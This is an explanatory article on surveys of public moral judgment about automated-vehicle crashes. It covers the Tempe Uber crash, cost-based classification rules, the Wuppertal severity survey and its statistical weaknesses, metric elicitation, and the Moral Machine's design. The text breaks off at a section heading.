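# Surveys of public moral judgment about automated-vehicle crashes, and how far their results can be trusted

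## Surveys about automated-vehicle crashes and what makes them valid

An automated vehicle is one that a computer drives for all or part of a trip. For about a decade, researchers have surveyed the public about how such a vehicle should behave when something goes wrong. They ask, for example, which of its mistakes would be worst, or whom it should spare if it cannot avoid a crash. Most of these surveys run on the web, and some of the researchers propose building the answers into the vehicle's software. Whether that is a good idea depends partly on ethics and partly on whether the surveys measure what people think.

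### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency.

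The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

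| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | standing still after each switch |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
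| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Putting an object in the wrong category like this is called misclassification. The wrong labels caused harm indirectly, because the software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions every time the label changed. It therefore repeatedly registered a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was standing still, or as a vehicle or bicycle staying in the next lane.

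Uber's software determined that the woman was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had designed the system to delay braking for one second when only very hard braking could prevent a collision, while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no danger. The car was still traveling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

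The NTSB blamed more than the labels. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, since she had been looking at her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Surveys that rate mistakes one at a time can miss this kind of problem. A car should not hit a bicycle any more than a person, so asking how bad it is to mistake one for the other would probably have missed what went wrong in Tempe, which was mostly the switching between labels.

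### Why somebody has to choose

Object-recognition software might give one patch of a camera image an 80% probability of being road and a 20% probability of being human. A rule then turns these probabilities into a single label that the rest of the system can act on. The simplest rule picks the most probable category. It is called the equal-cost rule because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. It labels this patch as road and the car drives on, even though one in five such patches is a person if the probabilities are accurate.

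The alternative is to give each mistake a confusion cost, a number saying how bad it is to predict one category when another is the true one. Suppose that overlooking a person is C times as bad as braking for an empty road, and let p be the probability that the patch is a person. Predicting "road" then carries an expected cost of p × C. Predicting "human" carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1. "Human" is the cheaper prediction whenever p × C is larger than 1 − p, which is the same as saying

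p > 1 / (1 + C).

With C = 1, the threshold is 50%, which is the equal-cost rule again. With C = 9, the car treats the patch as a person when the probability is at least 10%, and with C = 99, when it is at least 1%. The camera image does not determine C. An engineer who takes the most probable category without ever thinking about C has set it to 1, a value few people would defend if asked directly.

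Making C very large does not solve the designer's problem, because a car that brakes for every doubtful shadow is also dangerous. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis, each of which had caused an injury or set off an airbag. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too much caution. In one case, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo that had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

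Uber's one-second pause instead protected the car's occupants and the traffic behind from needless braking, but increased the risk to anyone who really was in the road. Either setting puts some people at risk for the benefit of others, and an engineer makes that decision whether or not it feels like one. The case for surveys starts from the idea that if choosing the setting is a moral judgment, perhaps the people who share the road should have a say in it.

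### Three kinds of question

Surveys about automated vehicles ask several kinds of questions. Some ask how bad it would be if the computer mistook a person for road, or road for a person. The answers correspond fairly directly to C, and at least one research group has collected them to fill in a whole table of confusion costs. Other surveys describe a crash that is certain to happen and ask who should be hit. The Moral Machine, a web experiment, gathered millions of such choices. Still others ask how to share risk in normal driving, where nobody is about to die. For example, a car is overtaking a cyclist while a truck comes the other way, and every inch of extra room for the cyclist brings the car an inch closer to the truck. Respondents say how much room the cyclist and the truck should each get.

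We can infer little from an answer to one of these questions about the answers to the others. A person who would spare a child before an adult has given no opinion on how readily a car should brake for shadows. The answers would also affect different parts of the software. Severity ratings bear on how the car labels what its sensors detect, and views about overtaking bear on how it routinely plans its path. A ranking of victims is useful only once the car has recognised the people in front of it and calculated that it must hit one of them. The Uber car had done neither, and 1.5 seconds before impact it was still planning to steer around an unknown object.

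Survey questions about victims derive from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track, and someone can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Philippa Foot introduced the case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later named it. Foot wanted to know why most people think it permissible to divert the trolley but wrong for a judge to have an innocent man executed to stop a riot that would kill five, though the numbers are the same. Stipulating two options with certain outcomes helps in answering that question. A car in traffic usually has more than two options, and very little about their outcomes is certain, so results from trolley cases need an extra argument before they apply to it.

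### How often driverless cars crash

It also matters how often the situations in these questions come up. Serious crashes of driverless cars are now rare, at least in Waymo's fleet, the one large American fleet whose crash rate outsiders can calculate, because Waymo publishes its mileage together with its crashes. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody (0.01 per million miles), while human drivers in the same areas would have had nearly sixty over that distance (0.21 per million miles). Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 expected at the human rate. These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for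 a meaningful comparison.

Those are the company's own figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did an independent check, and its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the main results. The researchers read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

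The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found no fatal crash in the federal reports for that period. It limits its conclusions to the vehicles it covers. This limit is justified because the other American companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. In China, where the company Apollo Go alone counts more than 118 million driverless miles, the government releases no crash data, as Understanding AI notes.

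Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle, which happened in San Francisco in January 2025 when a speeding SUV hit traffic at a red light, including an empty Waymo. Understanding AI also reports that in September 2025 a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was pulling into a parking lot. The rider was thrown in front of another vehicle and died in hospital. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). None of these crashes, as reported, involved anything like a choice between two victims.

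The newsletter's review of 78 crashes supports the same conclusion. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In only one case, a moving Waymo hit somebody in circumstances where it could plausibly share the blame. That crash happened near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off, and the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it struck a child. Understanding AI asks whether 17 miles per hour was already too fast for that street at that hour, which is a question about risk in normal driving.

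### From an answer to a design

Suppose that people in a survey rate the severity of a car mistaking a child for road at 9 out of 10. Using that rating to program a car requires three steps. Measurement goes from the answer to the judgment the person actually holds. Representation goes from the people who answered to the public. Justification goes from the public's judgment to what the car should do. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. For example, long, careful interviews with thirty engineers might measure their views very well without showing what anyone else thinks.

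A survey question needs construct validity, which means that it measures the judgment the researcher wants to measure. A question can lack it if respondents who think two outcomes equally bad have to pick one. Crash statistics can fail in the same way. Until June 2025, American companies had to report almost any physical contact, so a car that scraped its underside while entering a parking lot counted as a crash. Teoh and colleagues discarded the incidents that were not real crashes and judged only 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough that a police report was likely. The raw count was therefore a poor measure of danger, because most of the incidents were minor.

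Even a well-chosen measure has random error, which is scatter in no particular direction. In a survey, for example, a respondent who answers 8 today would have answered 7 yesterday. Random error shrinks as observations accumulate. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 71% below the human rate in Los Angeles but 4% above it in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little and a few more or fewer crashes could change the figure substantially. By June 2026 the cars had covered 21 million miles in Austin, and Waymo reported an injury-crash rate there 84% below the human rate. The two figures count different sorts of crash, so sample size does not explain the whole change.

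Bias is error in a consistent direction, and collecting more data in the same way does not remove it. About a third of the crashes in which human drivers injure someone are never reported to the police, so police records make human drivers look safer than they are. Ten more years of the same records would have the same gap. Similarly, if the wording of a question leads everyone to give a harsher rating, a survey of a million people will produce a very precise average that is still too harsh.

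The test of representation is external validity, or whether a result holds for people and situations other than those studied. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with hardly any snow. It does not cover freeways, from which California barred the company's driverless cars on 11 November 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three cars had driven into a closed construction zone and that another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, and the figures for city streets are as good as they were before. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes constantly, so old miles may describe a car that no longer exists. Survey results about the cars may also go out of date as more people ride in them or meet them on the street.

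Justification is a separate step that none of these four terms covers. A flawless survey of every adult in a country might show that most of them want automated vehicles to drive ten miles per hour over the limit whenever the surrounding traffic does. That would settle what the majority wants, but a designer would still have to ask whether the law allows it, and how much say a majority who mostly travel by car should have over a danger that falls mostly on pedestrians.

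## Rating how fatal a misclassification would be

In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) asked the public for numbers that engineers could use as confusion costs. They put the answers into a car's vision software and counted how many pedestrians it then missed. The survey appeared as a preprint in 2022 and as a journal article in 2023. The researchers work at universities in Wuppertal and Bochum, at Volkswagen and at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD. They neither recommend nor advise against using the resulting numbers in real cars.

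### From costs to a label

The software in question does semantic segmentation, which means that it labels every pixel of a camera image with a category such as road, human or vehicle. For a pixel x, a neural network gives each category y a probability p(y|x). Let c(k, y) be the cost of predicting category k when the true category is y, with a cost of zero for a correct prediction. The cost-based rule chooses the category k with the smallest value of

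Σ_y c(k, y) × p(y|x).

For each possible label, the rule multiplies the severity of each possible mistake by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the label with the lowest total.

In an example from Chan and colleagues, an image patch has a 60% probability of being street and a 40% probability of being a dog. Mistaking a dog for street carries a penalty of 2, and mistaking street for a dog carries a penalty of 1. The label "street" therefore has an expected penalty of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the label "dog" has one of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The rule assigns the label "dog", although "street" is more probable.

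When there are only two categories, the rule reduces to the earlier threshold 1 / (1 + C), where C is the cost of overlooking a human divided by the cost of a false alarm. With both costs written out, "human" is the cheaper label if

p(human) > c(human, road) / (c(human, road) + c(road, human)).

If, for example, a false alarm costs 10^3 and an overlooked human 10^5, the threshold is 1,000 / 101,000, or about 1%. Only the ratio between the costs matters, so a respondent who rates every mistake as ten times more serious does not change the car's behavior. Raising only the cost of a false alarm, to 10^4, moves the threshold to about 9%. The car would then drive on toward a patch with a 5% chance of being a person, even though the cost of overlooking a person has not changed.

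*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the same result in a simpler form, in which the two costs add up to 1 and the best threshold equals the cost of a false alarm. The proof assumes the model is calibrated, so that of the patches the network gives a 1% probability of being human, 1% really are human. If 5% are, the car will drive on in some cases where the same costs, applied to the true probability, would have made it brake.

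With more than two categories, the label with the lowest expected penalty can be one to which the network gives zero probability. Suppose the network gives a patch a 90% probability of being road, 10% of being a human and zero of being a vehicle. Let the penalty for missing a human be 100,000 if the label is "road" but only 1,000 if it is "vehicle", since the car would brake for a vehicle too. Let the penalty for mistaking road for a human be 10,000, and for mistaking road for a vehicle 1,000. The expected penalties are then 10,000 for "road", 9,000 for "human" and 1,000 for "vehicle", so the rule picks "vehicle". That may be a reasonable way to make a car brake, but it is a bad way to tell the rest of the software what is in the road. In Tempe, the Uber car predicted an object's path from its label.

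### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how changing the penalties for misclassification affects the detection of people. Recall is the share of real humans that the software detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real humans. Lowering the threshold for "human" raises recall, because the software misses fewer people, but usually lowers precision, because it mistakes more lampposts and shadows for people.

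Before there was a survey, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, measured this trade-off with costs that they had made up themselves. One table of costs, which they called altruistic, put the highest costs on overlooking people. Another, the egoistic one, favored the passenger and put the highest costs on overlooking fixed objects such as buildings. The third was the equal-cost rule, which they called robotistic. The costs ran from 1 to 1,000 in powers of ten. The team applied all three to the same network and the same street photographs, and obtained these figures for pixels showing people in the part of the image that is usually road:

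| Costs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% |
| Equal-cost | 94.98% | 89.87% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% |

With the altruistic costs, the software missed almost nobody, but about six in ten of the pixels it labeled as human showed something else. With the egoistic costs, it missed three in ten human pixels in front of the car and 45% of those in the part of the image that is usually sidewalk. According to the paper, the cost figures only roughly represent the two attitudes, and far more extreme tables are possible. The network was identical in all three cases, so the costs alone produced these differences.

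Engineers can also derive the costs from how often each category occurs, so that missing a rare category counts as a worse error. An earlier paper by the same group, *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019), compared this frequency-based rule with the equal-cost rule. The two gave the same result for most pixels, because the network was usually confident. They differed mainly at the edges between objects, where the frequency-based rule enlarged rare objects such as people. It also scattered isolated false detections across the image. Frequency is a poor substitute for a judgment about harm, because the rule favors people only for taking up few pixels, and it favors traffic signs for the same reason.

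In their 2019 paper, Chan and colleagues declined to say how heavily each kind of misclassification should count. They listed several ways to decide, including a strict rule against ever confusing a human with something else, a comparison of consequences, and a poll, which is the method the survey used.

### How the survey worked

Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people answered 5,045 questions on a web page, an average of just under ten each. Every question showed a photograph from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 European cities commonly used to train and test vision software. The researchers merged the Cityscapes categories into six: driveable surfaces, non-driveable surfaces, static objects, information (such as traffic signs), humans, and dynamic objects (such as cars and buses). They left out the sky because failing to detect it poses no danger.

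Respondents saw one object in the photograph marked in red and moved five sliders to rate how serious it would be if the software took the object for each of the five other categories. They rated each mistake relative to confusing a car with a bus. Each slider had seven positions, from 1 to 1,000,000, each worth ten times the one before. The value 1 was labeled "marginal", 10 "nearly harmless", 100 "fairly harmless" and 1,000,000 "fatal". The survey collected about 25,000 ratings across the 30 possible confusions.

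The researchers chose such a wide scale because ratings this large were needed to change the network's output gradually. A confident network gives most pixels a probability close to 0% or 100%. If it gives a half-hidden pedestrian a probability of 0.1%, the label changes to "human" only when overlooking a human is rated at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The scale therefore suited the software, but it may not have suited the respondents, who on average called the survey "challenging".

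The web page randomly assigned each respondent to answer either as a passenger of the automated vehicle or as a road user outside it. Both groups saw the same photographs, taken from the car, and only a written instruction told the second group to imagine standing outside. Any difference between the groups is therefore the effect of a sentence or two of text. The difference between passengers and people who are actually crossing the street might be larger or smaller.

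Merging the categories also left some mistakes unrated. Bicycles and cars are both dynamic objects, so no slider covered confusing one with the other, which was part of what went wrong in Tempe. Each respondent judged a particular scene, but the researchers averaged over all scenes. The resulting table has a single value for mistaking a human for road, whether the person is five meters in front of the bumper or far away on the sidewalk.

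### Differences between the groups

People who answered from outside the car gave a much higher severity rating to mistaking a human for a driveable surface than people who answered as passengers did. Their average was 10^5.51 (about 324,000) times the reference mistake, compared with 10^4.74 (about 55,000) times for passengers. The gap between women and men was larger, with averages of 10^5.65 (447,000) and 10^4.60 (40,000). Women gave higher ratings than men for most kinds of confusion, and men's average did not exceed women's for any confusion involving humans.

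To test whether such differences could be due to chance, Chan and colleagues calculated a statistic, F, which divides the variation between two groups by the variation within them. They then shuffled the group labels at random a million times and recalculated F each time. F was larger than in the real data in 0.52% of the shuffles when the groups were defined by perspective, and in none when they were defined by gender. The paper describes this share, the p-value, as the likelihood that the groups do not differ, which is a common misreading. The p-value is how often shuffling would produce so large a difference if the labels were unrelated to the ratings.

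A more serious problem is that the shuffle, as described, treats 5,045 answers as if they came from 5,045 people. The text describes assigning groups at random to cost valuations, and the formulas in the paper's appendix number the answers within each group but have no index for the person who gave them. Each person gave about ten answers, and people differ in how they use a scale, so someone who rates one mistake as "fatal" is likely to rate others high as well. A sound test would keep each person's answers together and shuffle people.

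This can matter a great deal. If two answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, an invented but not extreme figure, the 5,045 answers would contain about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. In a plain comparison of two averages, a p-value of 0.5% would then rise to about 14%, and a p-value of 0.0001% to about 1%. The real test combines thirty averages, so the exact correction would be different. But the effect of perspective may well be noise, while the gender difference is more likely to hold up after the correction. Reanalysing the original data would settle the question quickly. For perspective, the test could shuffle the assignments between people while keeping each person's answers together, which would match how the web page assigned them.

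The paper also makes a comparison that does not depend on this test, adding up the entry-by-entry differences between pairs of cost tables. The sum was 4.02 between the two perspectives, 3.69 between women and men, and 14.40 between all respondents and the equal-cost rule, which engineers use by default. The groups disagreed far more with this rule than with each other.

### The pedestrians each rule overlooked

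The researchers next put each group's average costs into the same network, a version of DeepLabV3+ trained by Nvidia, and ran it on Cityscapes photographs set aside for testing. They counted a person as overlooked unless the network labeled more than half of that person's pixels as human. They counted separately for two distances from the car, 46.5 meters and 20.6 meters, which they assumed were the braking distances at 50 km/h and 30 km/h.

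| Source of the costs | Average rating for taking a human for a driveable surface | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m | Human recall | Human precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger perspective | 55,000 | 534 | 77 | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| Outside perspective | 324,000 | 607 | 82 | 93.7% | 86.2% |
| Women | 447,000 | 599 | 81 | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Men | 40,000 | 550 | 79 | 94.2% | 85.6% |
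| Equal-cost rule | 1 | 745 | 90 | 91.8% | 88.2% |

Every group's costs did better than the equal-cost rule. The passengers' costs avoided 211 of that rule's 745 misses, or 28%, and lowered precision by 3.2 percentage points. Chan and colleagues think this loss could be acceptable given the lives at stake. It is much smaller than the 49 points lost with the altruistic costs in 2019. The public's costs did more damage to the labeling as a whole. A standard score for the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over all categories, fell from 90.0% to 81.6%. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a rule that treats mistakes unequally will accept more of the mistakes it rates as less serious.

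The preprint gives 2,394 as the number of pedestrians within the longer distance, but 534 would then be 22% of them, and the table has 13.5%. The percentages fit a total of about 3,942, so the digits were probably typed in the wrong order and the counts of overlooked people are unaffected. In the text, the outside perspective also has the best overall score of the survey groups, but in the table the passengers do. If somebody swapped two rows, the comparison of perspectives is in doubt, but the comparison of women and men would not be affected.

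The differences between the groups are harder to interpret than the advantage they all have over the equal-cost rule. Within the shorter distance, the four groups' costs led to between 77 and 82 missed people, which is almost no difference. Within the longer distance, the range was 534 to 607. The paper gives no margin of error for these counts, and the shuffling test doesn't provide one because it tests the ratings. Resampling the 520 respondents many times, recalculating the costs and repeating the count each time, would show how much 534 and 607 might change with different respondents.

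Overlooking a person in one photograph is also far from certain to cause a crash, because a car's camera takes many pictures a second, most automated vehicles have other sensors, and path-planning software can compensate for some errors. The authors make most of these points themselves. Their count includes anyone within braking distance and in view of the camera, so a person standing on the sidewalk counts as much as one stepping off it.

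*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes such differences into account by calculating how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of an error. In a standard set of driving recordings, between 70% and 84% of the objects that the software missed required so little braking that they were classed as "safe". When steering was measured instead, 98% to 99% of all errors were classed as safe. A raw count of misses therefore exaggerates the danger. These calculations can give different results for a missed pedestrian in the car's path and one across the street, whereas the survey gives both the same rating. They don't determine how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid one dangerous miss, which is what the survey was meant to find out.

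### Why harsher ratings led to more misses

The groups that rated overlooking a human as more serious ended up with classification rules that overlooked more humans. The rules based on women's ratings missed 49 more people than those based on men's, and the rules based on ratings from the outside perspective missed 73 more than those based on the passenger's. The authors attribute this to the ratios between the ratings for different mistakes. These groups also gave higher ratings to mistaking something else for a human, which makes the software less likely to label anything as human.

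In a hypothetical example, one group rates a false alarm at 10^3 and an overlooked human at 10^5, which gives a threshold of 1%. A second group rates the false alarm ten times as high, at 10^4, and the overlooked human about three times as high, at 10^5.5, which gives a threshold of about 3%. The second group's car would therefore ignore more people, even though that group rated overlooking a person as worse than the first group did.

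The upper end of the slider probably contributed. Women's average exponent for taking a human for a driveable surface was 5.65, and the maximum was 6. Since the positions are whole numbers, every answer below the maximum was at least 1 below it, so at least 65% of the answers must have been at the maximum. For the outside perspective, it was at least 51%. Some of these respondents might have gone higher if they could. Somebody who had rated false alarms at 10,000 could rate an overlooked human at most a hundred times worse, while somebody who had rated them at 100 could go up to ten thousand times worse. The scale therefore limited the ratios most for people who took all the mistakes most seriously.

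The ratios may not explain the whole reversal. At the border between a person and the road, the outside group's rating for an overlooked human was 5.9 times the passengers'. The ratios could explain extra misses there only if the group's rating for a false human was more than 5.9 times the passengers' too. Otherwise the extra misses must come from other borders, such as those between a person and a building or parked car behind them. Some could also come from compromise labels like the "vehicle" in the example above. A pedestrian labelled as a vehicle counts as overlooked, although a car would brake for either. Chan and colleagues do not break the misses down by the label the software assigned instead, so their results don't show how many were dangerous.

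The researchers concede that respondents who wanted a more cautious car probably did not foresee the result. This is a failure of construct validity. The researchers needed to know how many false alarms a person would accept to avoid overlooking somebody, but respondents used the sliders to rate how bad each mistake is, one object at a time. A respondent who rates mistaking a marked patch of road for a human as "fatal", perhaps imagining a pile-up after an emergency stop, has answered sensibly. She cannot know that her answer will be weighed against the one she gave three photographs earlier about a child. The researchers suggest showing people maps of the pedestrians that the car would miss under their ratings, so that they can correct any ratings that don't have the effect they intended.

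### Words, powers of ten and averages

The slider labels raise a related difficulty, because "fairly harmless" stood for 100 times the reference mistake and "nearly harmless" for 10 times. Few people who chose the first over the second can have meant that one mistake is exactly ten times worse than the other, but the software scores the choice that way. Two people with the same opinion could choose positions several steps apart if one went by the numbers and the other by the words. Ratings of this kind are good evidence of how people rank the mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how much worse they consider one than another, and the cost-based rule depends on the size of those differences.

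The researchers also had to combine the answers into one number, which they did by averaging the exponents. If one person answers 1 and another answers 1,000,000, the exponents are 0 and 6, their average is 3, and the combined rating is 1,000. The ordinary average is about 500,000. If both people rate a false alarm at 1,000, the first method makes the car treat a patch as human when the probability that it is human is at least 50%. The second lowers that threshold to 0.2%. The two people's individual answers would set thresholds of 99.9% and 0.1%, so the first method gives a result far from both, while the second gives one close to that of the person with the higher answer.

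One good reason to average exponents is that respondents rated everything relative to confusing a car with a bus, and they may have disagreed about how bad that is. Someone who considers that mistake trivial will give large multiples for everything else. When the same people rate two mistakes, these differences add the same amount to both averaged exponents, so they cancel out of the ratio between the two combined ratings. They generally do not cancel in ordinary averages of the multiples. Averaging exponents also makes sense if everyone is estimating the same quantity and is off by some factor in either direction.

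This way of averaging makes less sense if people really disagree. A few respondents who see little harm in overlooking a pedestrian can then lower the combined cost by a factor of ten or more, and one might doubt that they should have this power over the safety of others. With the ordinary average, the few who give the highest ratings determine almost all of the result. The median, the middle answer when all are put in order, would be less sensitive to either group. No method of averaging is neutral here, and the paper does not test how many pedestrians the car would have missed under the alternatives.

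### Asking people to compare outcomes

Other researchers have avoided the scale. Their method, metric elicitation, asks people to choose between two imperfect systems and infers from their choices how bad they consider each kind of error. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried it on ten people, using breast cancer diagnosis as the task. Each screen showed two diagnostic systems, with the number of correct diagnoses, missed cancers and false alarms per 100 patients, and participants clicked on the one they preferred. The systems differed only in their threshold, so the program could use the choices to estimate which threshold each person wanted. It halved the range of possible thresholds after every four comparisons and reached an answer in about twenty.

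The participants considered a missed cancer between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and six of the ten put it at six or seven times. The researchers then showed each person fifteen more pairs and compared their choices with those predicted from these ratios. For nine of the ten people, the predictions were right more than 85% of the time. However, the study had no baseline for comparison, and guessing that people always prefer fewer missed cancers might have been about as accurate.

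In interviews afterwards, Ali and colleagues asked which mistake was worse, and all ten participants had a clear answer. When asked how many times worse, none could answer with full confidence, and they agreed that comparing two systems was easier than giving a number. The participants were aged between 25 and 28 and all had university degrees, so it seems unlikely that a broader public would find the number easier. The Wuppertal survey asked for a number of this kind five times per photograph.

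Comparisons also have problems. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), a thesis that describes a user study of the same size, recommends showing results for a large number of cases, because people otherwise cannot tell similar systems apart. This would be important for cars, since a system that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and one that misses two look the same in a display of 100.

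The number of categories is another obstacle. Two categories require finding only one ratio, but six have 30 costs, and the number of comparisons grows accordingly. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) extends the method to more categories and adds other costs and rewards of using a system. It keeps the task manageable by giving each category one weight for correct predictions. These weights can show that finding humans matters more than finding traffic signs, but not that taking a human for road is worse than taking a human for a vehicle, which is the sort of distinction the 30 sliders were meant to capture.

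*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a Finnish survey on the screening of travelers, presented a single trade-off in plain numbers. Respondents read how many passengers a computer had flagged, and how many of those the police then found to be wanted criminals and how many innocent. The number of criminals ranged from 0 to 4 and the number of false alarms from 1 to 30, which made 150 versions of the story, and each respondent judged one. Respondents didn't have to invent a number or understand a probability, and the researchers could see how approval changed as the false alarms increased.

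A version for automated vehicles could ask respondents how many needless emergency stops they would accept for each additional pedestrian the car detects in time. If they accept up to 30, then C is 30, and the car should treat a patch as human when the probability that it is human is at least about 3%. Respondents would state the ratio themselves, but their answers would still depend on what they imagine happens to the car behind during a needless stop.

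## The Moral Machine's forced choices between victims

The Moral Machine, the largest survey of its kind, is a website that a team based at MIT launched in June 2016. Its users choose who dies when a car's brakes fail. Unlike the Wuppertal survey, which allowed for errors in the car's detection of what is in front of it, the Moral Machine assumes that the car identifies everyone correctly. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.6 million of these choices, made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

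### Thirteen crashes per session

The full wording of one scenario appears in *SimBench* (2025), a collection of survey data for testing how well language models imitate people. A self-driving car with sudden brake failure is heading for a pedestrian crossing. If it stays on course, it will kill a woman, a boy and a girl who are crossing. If it swerves, it will hit a concrete barrier and kill its passengers, who are a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. Visitors to the website saw each scenario as two pictures, with skulls marking those who would die, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The written description appeared only if they pressed a button.

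Each session had 13 scenarios. Two scenarios tested each of six features of the victims: species, age, gender, fitness, social status and number. The remaining scenario combined characters at random. The 20 characters were a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a large man, a large woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

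In most scenarios, the program drew the characters in pairs so that the two groups would differ mainly in the feature it was testing. In a gender scenario, for example, an elderly woman on one side faced an elderly man on the other, with up to five such pairs. In a number scenario, both groups started with the same characters and the program added extra ones to one side. Characters in species scenarios were matched less closely, so a dog could face a doctor or a criminal.

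The program also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the choice was between passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians had a green light, a red light or no light. Each arrangement of characters came in 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions, so the 1,421,927 arrangements make 25,594,686 possible scenarios. Number scenarios account for 82% of these and age scenarios for well under 1%, but every session included two of each.

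Victims always died, except in scenarios that users built themselves, where they could also use symbols for an injury or an unknown fate. After a session, users saw a summary of their choices next to the average of all other users. They could also fill in a questionnaire, which included sliders to show how much each feature mattered to them.

### How conjoint analysis separates the features

Suppose a respondent spares a boy crossing on green and sacrifices an elderly man crossing on red. The reason could be the boy's age, the traffic light, or a wish to keep the car in its lane, and we cannot tell which from one answer. Conjoint analysis solves this by varying many features at random and comparing averages over many answers. If younger and older people are equally likely to have a green light, the light cannot explain why respondents spare the younger ones more often.

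The result for each feature is its average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the probability that respondents spare a group when that one feature changes. For age, the formula is

AMCE = Σ_t [P(spared | younger, t) − P(spared | older, t)] × P(t).

Here t is a combination of all the other features, such as "pedestrians, green light, in the car's path", and P(t) is that combination's weight in the average. The invented example below has 200 answers about age, and the only other feature is which group is in the car's path.

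| | Answers | Younger group spared | Older group spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger group in the car's path | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Older group in the car's path | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Respondents spared a group in the car's path 70% of the time if it was younger and 20% of the time if it was older, a difference of 50 points. For a group out of the path, the figures were 80% and 30%, also a difference of 50 points, so the AMCE for age is 0.50. The AMCE for staying on course can be calculated from the same answers. The car stays on course when a respondent sacrifices the group in its path, which happened 30 times when that group was younger and 80 times when it was older. That is 55% of all answers, against 45% for swerving, so the AMCE for staying is 0.10.

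Because a younger group always faced an older one, this AMCE is the difference between two percentages that add up to 100. The real AMCE for age was 0.49, so respondents spared the younger group about three times in four. The AMCE for staying on course was 0.06, so respondents chose to stay on course about 53% of the time and to swerve about 47%. The conversion is approximate because Awad and colleagues weighted scenarios unequally to correct for having shown those without traffic lights more often.

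The calculation assumes that a person's answer to a scenario does not depend on earlier scenarios or on which outcome is on the left of the screen. It also assumes that the program assigns the features at random, which was not always possible. Passengers cannot jaywalk, for example, so comparing all pedestrians with all passengers would mix up the effect of being a pedestrian with the effect of breaking the law. Awad and colleagues therefore compared the two only in scenarios without traffic lights.

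### Whom people spared

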